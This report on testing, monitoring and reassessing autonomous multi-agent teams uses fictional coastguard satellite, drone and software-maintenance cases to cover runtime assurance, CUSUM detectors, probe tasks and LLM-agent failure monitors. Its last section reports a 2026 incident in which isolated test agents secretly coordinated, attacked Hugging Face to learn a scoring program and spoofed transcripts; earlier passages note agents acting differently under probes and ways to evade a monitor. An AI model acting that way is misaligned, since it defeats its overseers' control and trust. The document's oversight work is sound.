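US approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight used to require one pilot for each drone. The Las Vegas police received permission in September 2025 to use one pilot for several drones, and the New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. Skydio, which makes the drones, gives the limit as four per pilot in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. The FAA then created a faster process for public safety organisations, and Police1 lists 12 more agencies that received approval. DroneXL (2026) describes the pilot's workload as the regulator's central question, but notes that the announcement did not include the conditions of each waiver. Zipline (2026) reports 100,000 commercial flights and an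 approval for one pilot to oversee 100 aircraft.

These limits concern how many aircraft one person can supervise. They are weaker evidence about teams whose members rely on one another, because a delivery drone can usually finish its job even if its neighbours don't finish theirs. In simulations of the swarm that Verdoucq and colleagues studied, the critical setting changed with the number of drones, so success with a small team would not justify using the same setting in a large one.

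The coastguard could release its search drones in the following stages. Each stage changes one thing, so testers know where to look if results get worse. The numbers are fictional.

| Stage | Task | Area | Drones in a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | One bay | 4 |
| 2 | Search | One bay | 12 |
| 3 | Search | Whole coast | 12 |
| 4 | Search, then follow the vessel | Whole coast | 12 |

Before the first flight, the owner sets the conditions for stopping a stage. A collision or a drone that ignores a command to return ends the stage at once. The rule for missed boats has to allow for chance. Suppose each stage has 20 independent exercises with one planted boat each, and the owner stops the stage at the third miss. A team that finds 95 per cent of boats would have about an 8 per cent chance of being stopped in each stage, and one that finds 80 per cent would have a 79 per cent chance.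 Over four stages, the better team has about a one in four chance of at least one needless stop, so the owner should treat a stop as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the team is unfit.

Staging an update by sending new software to three satellites first limits the harm from a bad update, but it also creates the risk of running mixed versions in one team. Testers need to try the old and new versions together on the ground before the update begins. DoD also requires test organisations to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers should rehearse that return, because the old software may be unable to read memory that the new version wrote.

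At each stage, a named person accepts the remaining risk. Officials who clear an ordinary aircraft rely on a qualified pilot to handle the unexpected, and Costello and colleagues point out that a commanding officer has vouched for that pilot's judgement. Nobody vouches for an autonomous team's judgement unless the owner appoints someone to do so. DoD's guidebook advises recording the tolerated risk and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. The coastguard's director could sign a statement of the fleet's permitted use, its baseline, the unresolved doubts and the conditions for stopping. That signature would not cover the enlarged fleet if the coastguard later added a thirteenth satellite with a different camera.

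## Monitoring the team in operation

The coastguard's director approves the fleet on evidence gathered before launch. The owner can then monitor the fleet in orbit to find out whether it still behaves like the one the testers examined. Many of the most serious failures happen very rarely, so DoD's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends performance logs, user feedback, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and red teams (testers who try to make the fielded system fail).

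### What to watch

The owner needs measures at several scales, because a fault can appear at one scale and leave the others unchanged.

| Scale | Satellite fleet | Software-maintenance team |
|---|---|---|
| Agent health and inputs | Battery charge, camera contrast, mix of vessel sizes in the images | Response times, tool errors, subjects of the bug reports |
| Messages and coordination | Delay before a handover confirmation; vessels that the fleet lists as covered but has not seen for 10 minutes | Share of changes that the reviewer sends back; tasks that both coders receive |
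| Mission results | Share of suspicious vessels that patrol crews reach | Share of fixes that staff reopen or undo |
| Operating envelope | Wave height, number of satellites out of contact | Size of changes, services without automated tests |

Mission results matter most, but they arrive late. The software team's owner waits 30 days to see whether a fix lasts, so a fault that begins today will not fully show in that measure for a month. Coordination measures can give an earlier warning if testers have already shown that these measures predict mission results.

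The fleet may still work well outside its operating envelope, but its tests don't cover those conditions. It was tested only in waves up to 4 metres, so in waves of 5 metres the ground crew should not assume that a strait is clear because the fleet has reported nothing there. They should send a patrol aircraft if the strait matters.

#### How a team drifts while every monitor reads normal

Each satellite in a fictional fleet reports about 20 small boats a month. Chance alone moves that count up or down by four or five, so the engineers set each satellite's alarm at six or fewer. Then all twelve satellites learn to give small boats a lower priority, and each one's count falls to about 15. A satellite with that average would set off its own alarm in less than one month in 100. But the fleet's total falls from 240 to 180, well below a limit of 193 set by the same rule. The engineers would have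 caught the change if they had also charted the total. (Bad weather affects all twelve satellites at once, so in practice the total varies more than this and needs a wider limit.)

Adding up the counts does not reveal a fault between agents, as when satellites 7 and 8 lost their tanker. A monitor has to compare the list of covered vessels with the log of sightings to catch this kind of fault.

Sometimes the individual measures even improve while the team's work gets worse. If the software team's reviewer becomes too lenient, its queue shrinks, the coders' acceptance rate rises and the deployer releases more changes each day. A manager with a separate chart for each agent would see four agents doing better, and would not notice the problem until staff began to undo the agents' work.

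### Runtime assurance

Monitoring a measure for weeks is too slow when two drones are about to collide. Runtime assurance is the fast version: a simpler, separately verified monitor watches an agent and takes over when it approaches a limit. DoD describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, works as follows in one of the coastguard's search drones:

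1. The main controller, which may be too complex to verify, proposes the next move.
2. The monitor works out whether the worst possible move could, within one time step, put the drone where it can no longer avoid a collision.
3. If so, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller that brakes or steers away.
4. The switch returns control once the drone has a wider margin, which stops it from flipping back and forth at the limit.

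The limit has to come well before the danger. In a fictional case, two drones approach each other at a combined 10 metres per second. Each can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and they must stay 2 metres apart. If both brake, they need this distance to stop closing:

d = v² / 4a = 10² / (4 × 5) = 5 metres

The drones could therefore still brake in time when they are 7 metres apart. But the monitor checks only every tenth of a second. If both drones accelerate towards each other between checks, the gap shrinks by about 1 metre, and their higher speed raises the braking distance to about 6 metres. So the monitor has to switch when they are about 9 metres apart.

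*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to these methods, describes two schools of thought on the backup. In the first, engineers verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic so that they don't have to verify the main controller. In the second, they assume nothing about the backup controller. The system checks the backup's plan during flight and keeps the most recent safe path, which it can return to at any time.

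#### When one agent's fallback endangers another

The 9-metre limit assumes that both drones brake. If the other flies straight on, the first has to cancel the whole closing speed, which takes v²/2a, or 10 metres. A drone that brakes suddenly may also be hit by the one behind it.

Fallbacks can do harm without a collision. A satellite with a low battery may turn its panels to the sun, which protects the satellite but makes it lose the vessel it was following. In the software team, the deployer may respond to errors by restoring yesterday's program because it has not been told that a coder converted the customer records to a format the old program cannot read.

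Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) address collisions of this kind in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*. Every agent has its own monitor, switch and backup controller, and the monitor takes into account the positions and speeds of the agent and its neighbours. Two agents that need to keep apart each make half of the required correction, which keeps the pair safe without either needing to know the other's plans. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if it starts in a safe state and every agent uses the scheme.

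The researchers tested the scheme in simulation on 15 robots that move as a flock. Without it, robots repeatedly came too close to one another during the first 40 seconds. With it, none did, and the backup controllers were in control for an average of only 2.47 per cent of the time. This was one pair of runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the simulation. The proof applies to identical agents that sense one another accurately, and the researchers left mixed teams and physical machines to later work. It does not cover a fleet with satellites from two suppliers, or a drone whose neighbour has lost its position sensor.

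A team can still fail its mission when every machine in it is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing safety filters mainly check for collisions and similar local dangers. It proposes also checking whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget. For the fleet, an equivalent monitor would reject a manoeuvre that is safe for satellite 3 but uses the charge the satellite needs to watch a strait an hour later.

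DoD warns that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge when many conditions matter at once. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own tests. Those tests should include several agents switching to backup mode together, since a patch of bad weather could cause half a swarm to switch within seconds.

### A detector for slow changes

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is suited to detecting a gradual rise in failures. It adds up small pieces of evidence until they pass a threshold, whereas an ordinary control chart tests each point separately and can miss a modest change that persists.

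In this fictional example, staff normally have to undo 2 per cent of the software team's changes within a day. The owner wants to know if that rate rises to 6 per cent. After each change, the chart updates a score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here Sₜ is the score after change *t*, and the score starts at zero. The weight wₜ is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the result fits a 6 per cent failure rate than a 2 per cent one:

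- for a failure, w = ln(0.06 / 0.02) = +1.10
- for a success, w = ln(0.94 / 0.98) = −0.042

It therefore takes about 26 successes to cancel one failure. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of successes does not hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4. Any four failures within 13 changes will trigger it, as will any five within 40.

The owner can estimate the chart's performance from the average weight per change. This is +0.0267 when the true failure rate is 6 per cent and −0.0189 when it is 2 per cent. With a threshold of *h*, an approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald gives:

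average changes before a true alarm = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0267

average changes between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0189

With a threshold of 4, the alarm would go off about 110 changes after the failure rate rises, and a healthy team would set off a false alarm about once every 2,600 changes. At 12 changes a day, that is about nine working days to detect the rise and 217 working days between false alarms. In those nine days, staff would undo about seven changes instead of two.

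| Threshold | Changes before a true alarm | Changes between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77 | 850 |
| 4 | 110 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 6 | 190 | 21,000 |

Raising the threshold by one adds about 37 changes to the delay but makes false alarms roughly three times rarer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a late alarm would do compared with a false one. An owner whose staff can investigate an alarm in an hour might choose 3, while one who has to halt the service should choose a higher threshold. Before the chart goes live, the owner should decide how people must respond to an alarm.

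Wald's approximation ignores overshoot. Each failure adds 1.10 to the score, so the score usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. Both true averages are therefore longer than the table shows. The formulas also assume that changes fail independently. If one faulty tool spoils four changes in an afternoon, the chart will raise an alarm even though the team's usual failure rate has not changed.

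The chart is also slow to detect increases in the failure rate that are smaller than the one its designers chose. If the rate rises only to 3 per cent, the average delay grows to about 630 changes, or more than ten working weeks.

### Systems that learn in service

Test results for a system that learns in service describe it only at the time of the test, and its performance may later drift from what the mission needs. DoD also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The skills a system rarely uses are most at risk. For example, a satellite that sees cargo ships every day and a smuggler's speedboat twice a year will learn almost entirely about cargo ships while in orbit.

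When the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) appeared, developers trained and tested most AI models, then deployed them unchanged rather than letting them learn on their own in the field. The report calls for regression tests whenever developers retrain a model under operational conditions. Corrupted or poisoned data can make a model much worse, even though people expect more operational data to improve it, and the damage may go undetected.

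An owner can check skills the team rarely uses with probe tasks, which are scheduled tasks with known answers. To test the fleet, a hired 10-metre boat could switch off its transponder in a busy strait. To test the software team, testers could mix an old bug report, with the names changed, in with the real ones.

A few probes a month can reveal a large drop in a fleet's detection rate. If a healthy fleet finds 90 per cent of hired boats, and the coastguard sends out ten each month, the fleet will miss four or more in only about 1 per cent of months. If its true rate drops to 60 per cent, it will miss four or more in 62 per cent of months, so an alarm set at four misses would catch the drop within two months about 85 per cent of the time. Ten probes are too few to reliably detect a drop from 90 to 85 per cent, so the coastguard would need to combine many months of results in a CUSUM chart.

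Probes have to test the team as well as its members. A hired boat that crosses from one satellite's area into another's also tests the handover between them. A flaw planted in a coder's change shows whether the reviewer has become lenient.

The agents can also learn from the probes. A satellite that is probed with a hired boat every month may stay good at finding small boats only because of these probes, while losing skills that nobody probes. Testers can limit this by running some probes on a copy of the agent's software and memory and then deleting the copy. They should also vary the tasks, because an agent that recognises a probe may behave differently than it does in real work.

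### A proposal to record tests on a distributed ledger

To judge a probe or a real mission, evaluators need to know what each agent did and in what order. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a paper from the US National Security Agency, proposes recording this on a distributed ledger. Each participant holds a copy of the record. A consensus procedure makes all the copies agree on the entries and their order without a central authority, and nobody can later alter an entry unnoticed.

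The paper argues for this because tests are hard to repeat. Light, weather, radio delay and the agents' learning differ every time, and agents from different organisations may receive updates on different schedules. Evaluators should therefore test the team while it works and record as much as possible. Central data collection can lose the exact order of events, and it stops if the central computer fails. The ledger would hold each agent's position, timing, messages, model version and confidence.

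In the paper's scenario, machines from several agencies search a canyon for missing hikers. When one aircraft goes silent, evaluators use the ledger to trace the cause to a sensor fault that began over dense foliage. They then check whether the other machines covered the gap.

The scenario is hypothetical. The paper refers to initial feasibility experiments but reports no trial results, and it says the ledger's effectiveness with large, varied data "remains to be empirically tested". It also lists unsolved problems with privacy, shared data formats and scale. Scale is a problem because more agents create more entries and longer delays.

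Consensus does not guarantee that an entry is true. If a satellite misjudges its position, all twelve copies of the ledger will contain the same error. An agent that loses contact also cannot add to the ledger until it reconnects. For the coastguard, which owns its whole fleet, ordinary logs with numbered messages would provide much of the benefit. The ledger is easier to justify when rival organisations share a mission and none trusts another to keep the records.

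### Detecting failures while language-model agents work

Researchers have begun to build monitors that follow a run by language-model agents and raise an alarm before it ends. Their published scores can mislead, because a monitor can score well by detecting failures only after they happen. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied individual language models that sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. A rule based only on response length separated good responses from bad ones almost perfectly, but it raised the alarm only after the model had reached its output limit.

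De Negri and colleagues instead set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5 per cent of healthy validation responses would raise an alarm, then measured when the first alarm came. On two models, monitors that read the model's internal signals usually raised the alarm before the repetition began, typically by 137 to 232 tokens. On a third model, their alarms mostly came too late.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to audit agent teams. After every step, the auditor is given only the run so far, and either lets the team continue or raises an alarm and names the faulty step and agent. The table compares it with a much larger model in the same role and with two methods that Dubey tested on single agents.

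| Method | Failed runs caught | Healthy runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' auditor | 59.5%, at the exact step | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as auditor | 54.0%, at the exact step | 43.2% |
| Dubey's statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Dubey's fixed checks | 96% | 0% (0 of 63) |

If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, the small auditor would identify the right step in about 12 of them and interrupt about 24 healthy runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would interrupt about 423 healthy runs. The small auditor's 2.4 per cent rate of interrupting healthy runs may be optimistic for ordinary work, because the researchers removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or strayed from their goals, and real teams often make such mistakes and recover.

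Dubey's statistical monitor learns what healthy runs look like and adds up departures from them using a cumulative sum (CUSUM). It needs time to gather evidence, but 61 per cent of failures in runs from the AgentForesight collection ended within three steps of the first error. With the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught only 4.8 per cent of those failures. Owners also have to recalibrate the monitor for each system, including when they change a coder's model. After Dubey calibrated it on one model and moved it to another, it raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs.

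The fixed checks combine Dubey's recalculation of totals with a check that the agent made every tool call the task required. On 120 later runs with new tasks, they caught 93 per cent of failures, again with no false alarms. The software team could use the same kind of check for its own rules, including the rule that the reviewer must accept the exact version released.

In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and Wu (2026) monitored a three-agent team for loops, shrinking budgets, unproductive searches and unstable tools. In failed runs that triggered a warning, the team used 58.1 per cent of its tokens after the first warning. In a pilot on ten tasks, the team responded to warnings by varying its searches or demanding evidence, and the share of tokens used after a warning fell from 64 to 30 per cent. This saves money,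 but the pilot does not show that more tasks succeed.

Pitre and colleagues tested warnings of errors in debates between agents, counting only those that came before the error. Their method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than never warning. They advise against relying on agents' stated confidence. They also suggest matching the response to the predicted error, for example by checking the evidence when agents are likely to agree too early.

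### Failures that monitoring misses

A monitor that raises an alarm only after several failures cannot protect against a failure that must never happen. The first vessel the fleet loses may be the one carrying weapons, and that loss would add 1.10 to a CUSUM's score, which is not enough to raise an alarm.

Monitors also miss what their designers did not think to measure. Dubey's statistical monitor missed slow changes of goal, and no monitor of this kind can detect a plausible but wrong number without something outside the run to compare it with. The same problem arises with boats the fleet ignores, because its data look the same whether it failed to report smugglers or there were none to report.

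Owners need some information that does not come from the team. The coastguard can compare the fleet's reports with sightings by patrol boats, and have people search a random sample of the images in which the satellites found nothing. The software team's owner can ask a programmer to read 20 accepted changes a month, chosen at random.

An attacker who knew the settings of the software team's chart could exploit the gaps by sabotaging just enough changes to hold the failure rate at 3 per cent. The alarm would take more than ten weeks, on average, to sound.

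## Independent reassessment after a mission change or an attack

When monitoring shows that a team of agents has changed, someone has to decide how much of the old test evidence still applies and whether the team may keep working in the meantime. If the owner leaves these decisions until then, the people who depend on the team will press to keep it in service. Owners therefore set triggers in advance, which are events or measured thresholds that require them to reassess the system. The most serious triggers require an independent reassessment, which is a new evaluation by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did.

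### Triggers and responses

The table gives a set of triggers that would suit both the satellite fleet and the software-maintenance team.

| Trigger | What stops | Evidence that lapses | Tests to run | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mission or region | The new use; the old service can continue | Mission results, the hazard analysis, estimates based on the old region | Regression tests of shared functions; new mission trials | Owner |
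| Model or code update | Release beyond a small trial group | Results for the changed part and for everything that uses its output | Old and new versions on the same cases; handovers; mixed versions | Programme manager, or the owner if the change affects a "never" requirement |
| Changed team make-up | Joint work with the new member | Team results; the other members' own results survive | Every pair that includes the new member, then the whole team | Programme manager, or the owner for a new supplier |
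| Learned behaviour | Further learning | Results for the skills that changed and for rarely used skills | Probe tasks for every agent | Operations chief restricts the service; owner restores it |
| Monitor alarm | The affected task, if a missed failure would do more harm than a needless stop | None until staff confirm the alarm | Check of the records, then replays | Operations chief |
| New vulnerability | The exposed function | Earlier adversarial tests of that function | The new attack on an isolated copy; all past attacks after the repair | Security officer restricts the service; owner restores it |
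| Confirmed compromise | The affected member and any authority it has over others | Everything about that member; security evidence for every member it could reach | Tests for spread; staged readmission | Owner, after an independent reassessment |

The owner has to fill in the last column because DoD's guidebook on autonomous systems covers testing after acceptance but excludes organisational roles.

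If the trigger for reassessment is "a significant update", staff will argue about what counts as significant. The number of changed lines is a poor substitute, because one new line in the handover rule can do more harm than a thousand in the ground crew's display. A list of the parts of the system that require a retest whenever they change is better.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the fleet's owner requires a full retest when an update lowers the simulated detection rate by more than 1 percentage point. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.4 points would take the rate from 95 to 91 per cent without triggering a retest. If staff instead compare each update with the last baseline that independent testers evaluated, rather than with the previous version, the third update would trigger one.

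Owners also need to know about changes that suppliers make. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs US national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The maintenance team's owner could ask for a similar clause that also requires enough notice to test a replacement model.

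Programs that write code also raise the question of who approves their changes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. Under such rules, the maintenance team's deployer would need a person's approval, not just the reviewer agent's, to release a change to a login system.

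### The retest duties in Directive 3000.09

The most detailed official requirements for retesting autonomous systems are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive applies to weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a fleet that only watches ships, but the fleet's owner could still choose to follow its retesting rules.

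After a weapon system completes its initial operational testing, any further change must go through verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. They also look for new operating states (distinct modes of the system) and run extra tests of how the system behaves in each new or revised state.

The directive separately addresses changes in how a system moves between states. A state transition matrix shows which moves are possible. The fictional matrix below is for one of the fleet's satellites.

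| From | To search | To follow | To hand over | To safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow | No | – | Yes | No |
| Hand over | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Safe mode | Yes | No | No | – |

In safe mode, a satellite turns its panels to the sun and does nothing else. Suppose engineers protect weak batteries by letting a satellite switch directly from following a vessel to safe mode. The update adds no states and changes one entry in the matrix. But the satellite can now stop following a vessel without a confirmed handover, and if several batteries run low on the same night, several satellites may do so at once. Testing one satellite would confirm only that the battery protection works. This is a good reason for the directive's rule that a changed matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.

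The organization that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to identify when a change in the design or operating environment calls for more tests. These duties cover learning in service less clearly. A satellite that has learned to ignore small boats still has the same states and transitions, so only monitoring could detect the change.

Some changes need fresh approval from senior officials as well as new tests. If an autonomous weapon requires senior review, three officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must approve it again if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the new version falls outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

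Scharre (2023) pointed out that the 2023 revision no longer requires testing to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, only to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement. The newer wording is more realistic, but it leaves open how much confidence is enough, so an owner who borrows these rules should specify that level in numbers.

The directive's 2023 text may not stay in force for long. On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Shanahan, a veteran of such policy debates, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul, Breaking Defense reported. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons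 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. Planners should check for a newer edition before they rely on the duties above.

### Changes approved in advance

Civilian regulators have tried to avoid fully reviewing every update by letting developers declare some changes beforehand. The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

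The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the method it will use to develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

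The fleet's owner and the independent testers could agree on such a plan before launch. A hypothetical plan might allow engineers to retrain the recognition model on new images of the same kinds of vessel. The engineers would then test it on 5,000 images they have never seen, and release it only if accuracy does not fall by more than 2 percentage points for any size of vessel. The plan would not cover a new kind of target or a change to the handover rule.

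When an owner applies plans written for single devices to a team, some combinations of members can go untested. For example, one plan might cover updates to the maintenance team's coders and another might cover updates to its reviewer. The developers test a new coder with the old reviewer and a new reviewer with the old coders, and both tests pass. If they then release the two updates in the same week, nobody has tested the new coder with the new reviewer. A team's plan therefore has to specify which members may change at the same time and require a test of the combination that will run.

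### From ships to wildfires

In the first fictional case, the government asks the coastguard to use its satellites to watch for wildfires during the summer. Repeating every test would take months, and relying on the old results would be reckless, so the testers use change-impact analysis to find which results still hold. They list what will change, trace which claims each change affects, and pick the tests relevant to those claims.

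The satellites will get a new recognition model for smoke, a new rule for ranking targets, a map of forests to replace the list of straits, and a link to the fire service. The cameras, radios, flight computers and handover messages stay the same.

| Claim about the shipping fleet | What it depends on | Status for wildfires |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras point to within 0.05 degrees | Hardware | Survives |
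| The fleet finds at least 90 per cent of vessels of each size | Recognition model; images of the sea | Lapses |
| A satellite observes every strait at least every 20 minutes | Orbits; list of straits | Lapses; engineers recalculate it for forests |
| Every decision takes under 2 seconds | Flight computer; number of targets | Lapses if fires produce more targets than shipping did |
| Two sightings less than 2 km apart are the same target | Size of a ship | Lapses |
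| A satellite keeps its target until another confirms taking it over | Handover messages; agreement on what the target is | Survives only in part |
| Outsiders cannot send commands to the fleet | Encryption keys; ground station | Survives for the radio links; lapses for the new link |

The handover claim can fail even though nobody has changed the handover software. A fire front can be 6 kilometres long. Suppose satellite 4 watches its northern end and satellite 9 its southern end, and the controller has merged their sightings into one fire. When satellite 4 offers to hand over the fire, satellite 9 confirms because it is already watching that fire. Satellite 4 then moves on, leaving no satellite watching the northern end, although both followed the tested rule exactly. Testers who traced only the changed code would have missed this failure, so they also need to trace the assumptions about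 the world that the code relies on.

The testers then sort their 400 stored tests. Ninety concern only ships, and the testers set these aside for the autumn. Another 160 involve something that has changed, so they repeat them all, starting with the tests of "never" requirements. The remaining 150 seem unaffected.

Their judgement about those 150 could be wrong, so they also run 29 of them, chosen at random. If a tenth of the 150 would now fail, the sample has at least a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the failures. A failure in the sample would mean the analysis had missed a dependency, and the testers would have to find it and run the other 121. Including the sample, they repeat 189 of the 400 tests, which leaves time to write new ones for smoke, long fire fronts and the link to the fire service.

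Live evidence will be scarce. Even if the fleet reports all 12 of the fire service's controlled burns, the result supports a claimed detection rate of no more than 78 per cent, the same figure as for the 12 exercises in orbit. On that evidence, the owner could approve the fleet to supplement the existing lookouts but not to replace them.

The case becomes harder if the coastguard wants the satellites to watch ships and fires at the same time. Watching fires then becomes a fifth operating state, which adds as many as eight possible transitions to the original 12. The two missions also compete for cameras and ground-station time, so testers need trials in which a vessel stops broadcasting its position during a large fire.

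When the fleet returns to monitoring shipping in the autumn, the earlier test results apply only to the old baseline. Satellites that spent the summer learning about smoke may have become worse at recognising small boats. The ground crew should restore the software and memory it saved in the spring, then run the standard shipping cases and a round of probes with hired boats.

### After a satellite is compromised

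In the second fictional case, an engineer compares two sets of logs and finds that satellite 5 has carried out three commands that nobody on the ground crew sent. The first command dates from 40 days ago.

The crew first isolates satellite 5 by cancelling its encryption keys, so that the other satellites ignore its messages, and then gives its work to neighbouring satellites. The crew does not restart satellite 5, because this would erase the working memory that investigators need. The fleet can run on eleven satellites, but if the crew suspects two more, the fleet will be outside its operating envelope and the coastguard will need patrol aircraft over the most important straits.

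Next, investigators copy the satellite's logs, memory and software to storage that no satellite can write to. An intruder who controls a satellite can falsify its logs, so investigators compare the messages it recorded sending with those the other eleven received. They also review the satellite's work since the break-in. If it reported 60 vessels as harmless in those 40 days, the coastguard needs to check those reports against other sources.

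To restore a trusted baseline, the crew can draw on monthly copies of each satellite's memory. The latest copy, made ten days ago, is useless because the intruder was already inside by then. The copy from 40 days ago is doubtful too, because the first command the engineer found may not have been the first thing the intruder did. The safest choice is the signed software from before launch with no learned memory, but the satellite then loses everything it has learned in orbit. That software also has the weakness that let the intruder in, so engineers have to repair it on all twelve satellites. The repair is a code update, which triggers its own reassessment.

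To check whether the attack spread from satellite 5, the testers list every satellite that acted on one of its messages. They compare each one's software with the signed version and run probe tasks to look for false lessons in its memory, which the software comparison would miss.

A clean result for every satellite is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose each of the other eleven had a 20 per cent chance of being affected, and a test catches 90 per cent of affected satellites and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a satellite is affected although it passed is:

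(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

Each satellite has only a 2.4 per cent chance of being affected, but the chance that at least one of the eleven is affected is about 24 per cent. A second test of the same quality that works in a different way would cut the 24 per cent to about 3 per cent. The calculation assumes that the satellites' chances are independent and that an intruder who evades one test is no more likely to evade the other, so the true risk may be higher.

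**Readmitting the satellite in stages.** The conditions below are fictional.

| Stage | What satellite 5 may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose actions that nobody carries out | For 14 days, its proposals match those of a clean copy on the ground with the same inputs |
| 2 | Search, while another satellite covers the same water | It reports every planted boat that its partner reports in 20 passes |
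| 3 | Follow vessels and hand them over to two named partners | No breach in 30 handovers, some with delayed messages |
| 4 | Full service | Independent evaluators report on the whole recovery, and the owner signs a new approval |

A patient intruder could behave perfectly through all of these stages. The trials show that the rebuilt satellite works, and they limit the harm if something is still wrong, but the case for trusting it depends on the new keys, the verified software and the repair.

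The owner's staff can replace a compromised coder agent in the software-maintenance team by deleting it, installing a new copy from the signed release and changing every password it could use. Reviewing its past work takes longer. If it wrote 200 changes after the break-in, they may all still be in the live system, and people have to review them. The reviewer agent should not do this review, because it already approved the changes.

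### What makes an evaluator independent

Evaluators' independent authority matters most after an incident, when their findings could embarrass the people who built or approved the system. Evaluators need to choose their own questions and decide when they have enough evidence. They also need funding that the programme cannot withdraw, because a programme that runs over budget could otherwise save money by cancelling the reassessment.

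In the US military, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the head of the defence department and to Congress, not to the programmes under test. A Senate bill would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could bring testers closer to the people who use the machines and speed up testing, but it would also place the testers under a commander whose success depends on fielding those machines. The provision was only in the Senate's version and may not become law.

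Each round of testing needs new data that the developers have not seen. Once developers have seen the cases that the fleet failed, they can fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators can report, for example, that the fleet failed on small boats near harbours, but withhold the images and use new ones in the next round.

Evaluators also need the complete logs and a working copy of every model. With logs alone, they can form a theory about why an agent misbehaved, but they need the model to test that theory by replay.

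Finally, the assessors need the freedom to publish. The contract can let the owner remove passwords and other details that would help an attacker, provided that the owner cannot alter the conclusions and the report marks every removal.

#### The review of the July 2026 incident

A recent review met these conditions only in part. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents apparently did this to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

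In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found over six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents behaved as a team, although the test design assumed they could not. This is important for testers of teams because results for one isolated agent would have given little warning of it. The agents' own records were not fully reliable, since noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the reviewers examined were spoofed.

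The reviewers had not built the system, and noze reports that METR took no payment. But OpenAI controlled much of what they could do. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the work that OpenAI set the period in scope, 7 to 13 July. Readers of the *Brief independent investigation* objected on the forum LessWrong that the activity had started before this period and continued after it, and that the reviewers could answer only a fixed list of seven questions.

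The reviewers also had limited access. OpenAI planned for two days on site, then invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers could study what the model had done but could not replay its decisions under other conditions.

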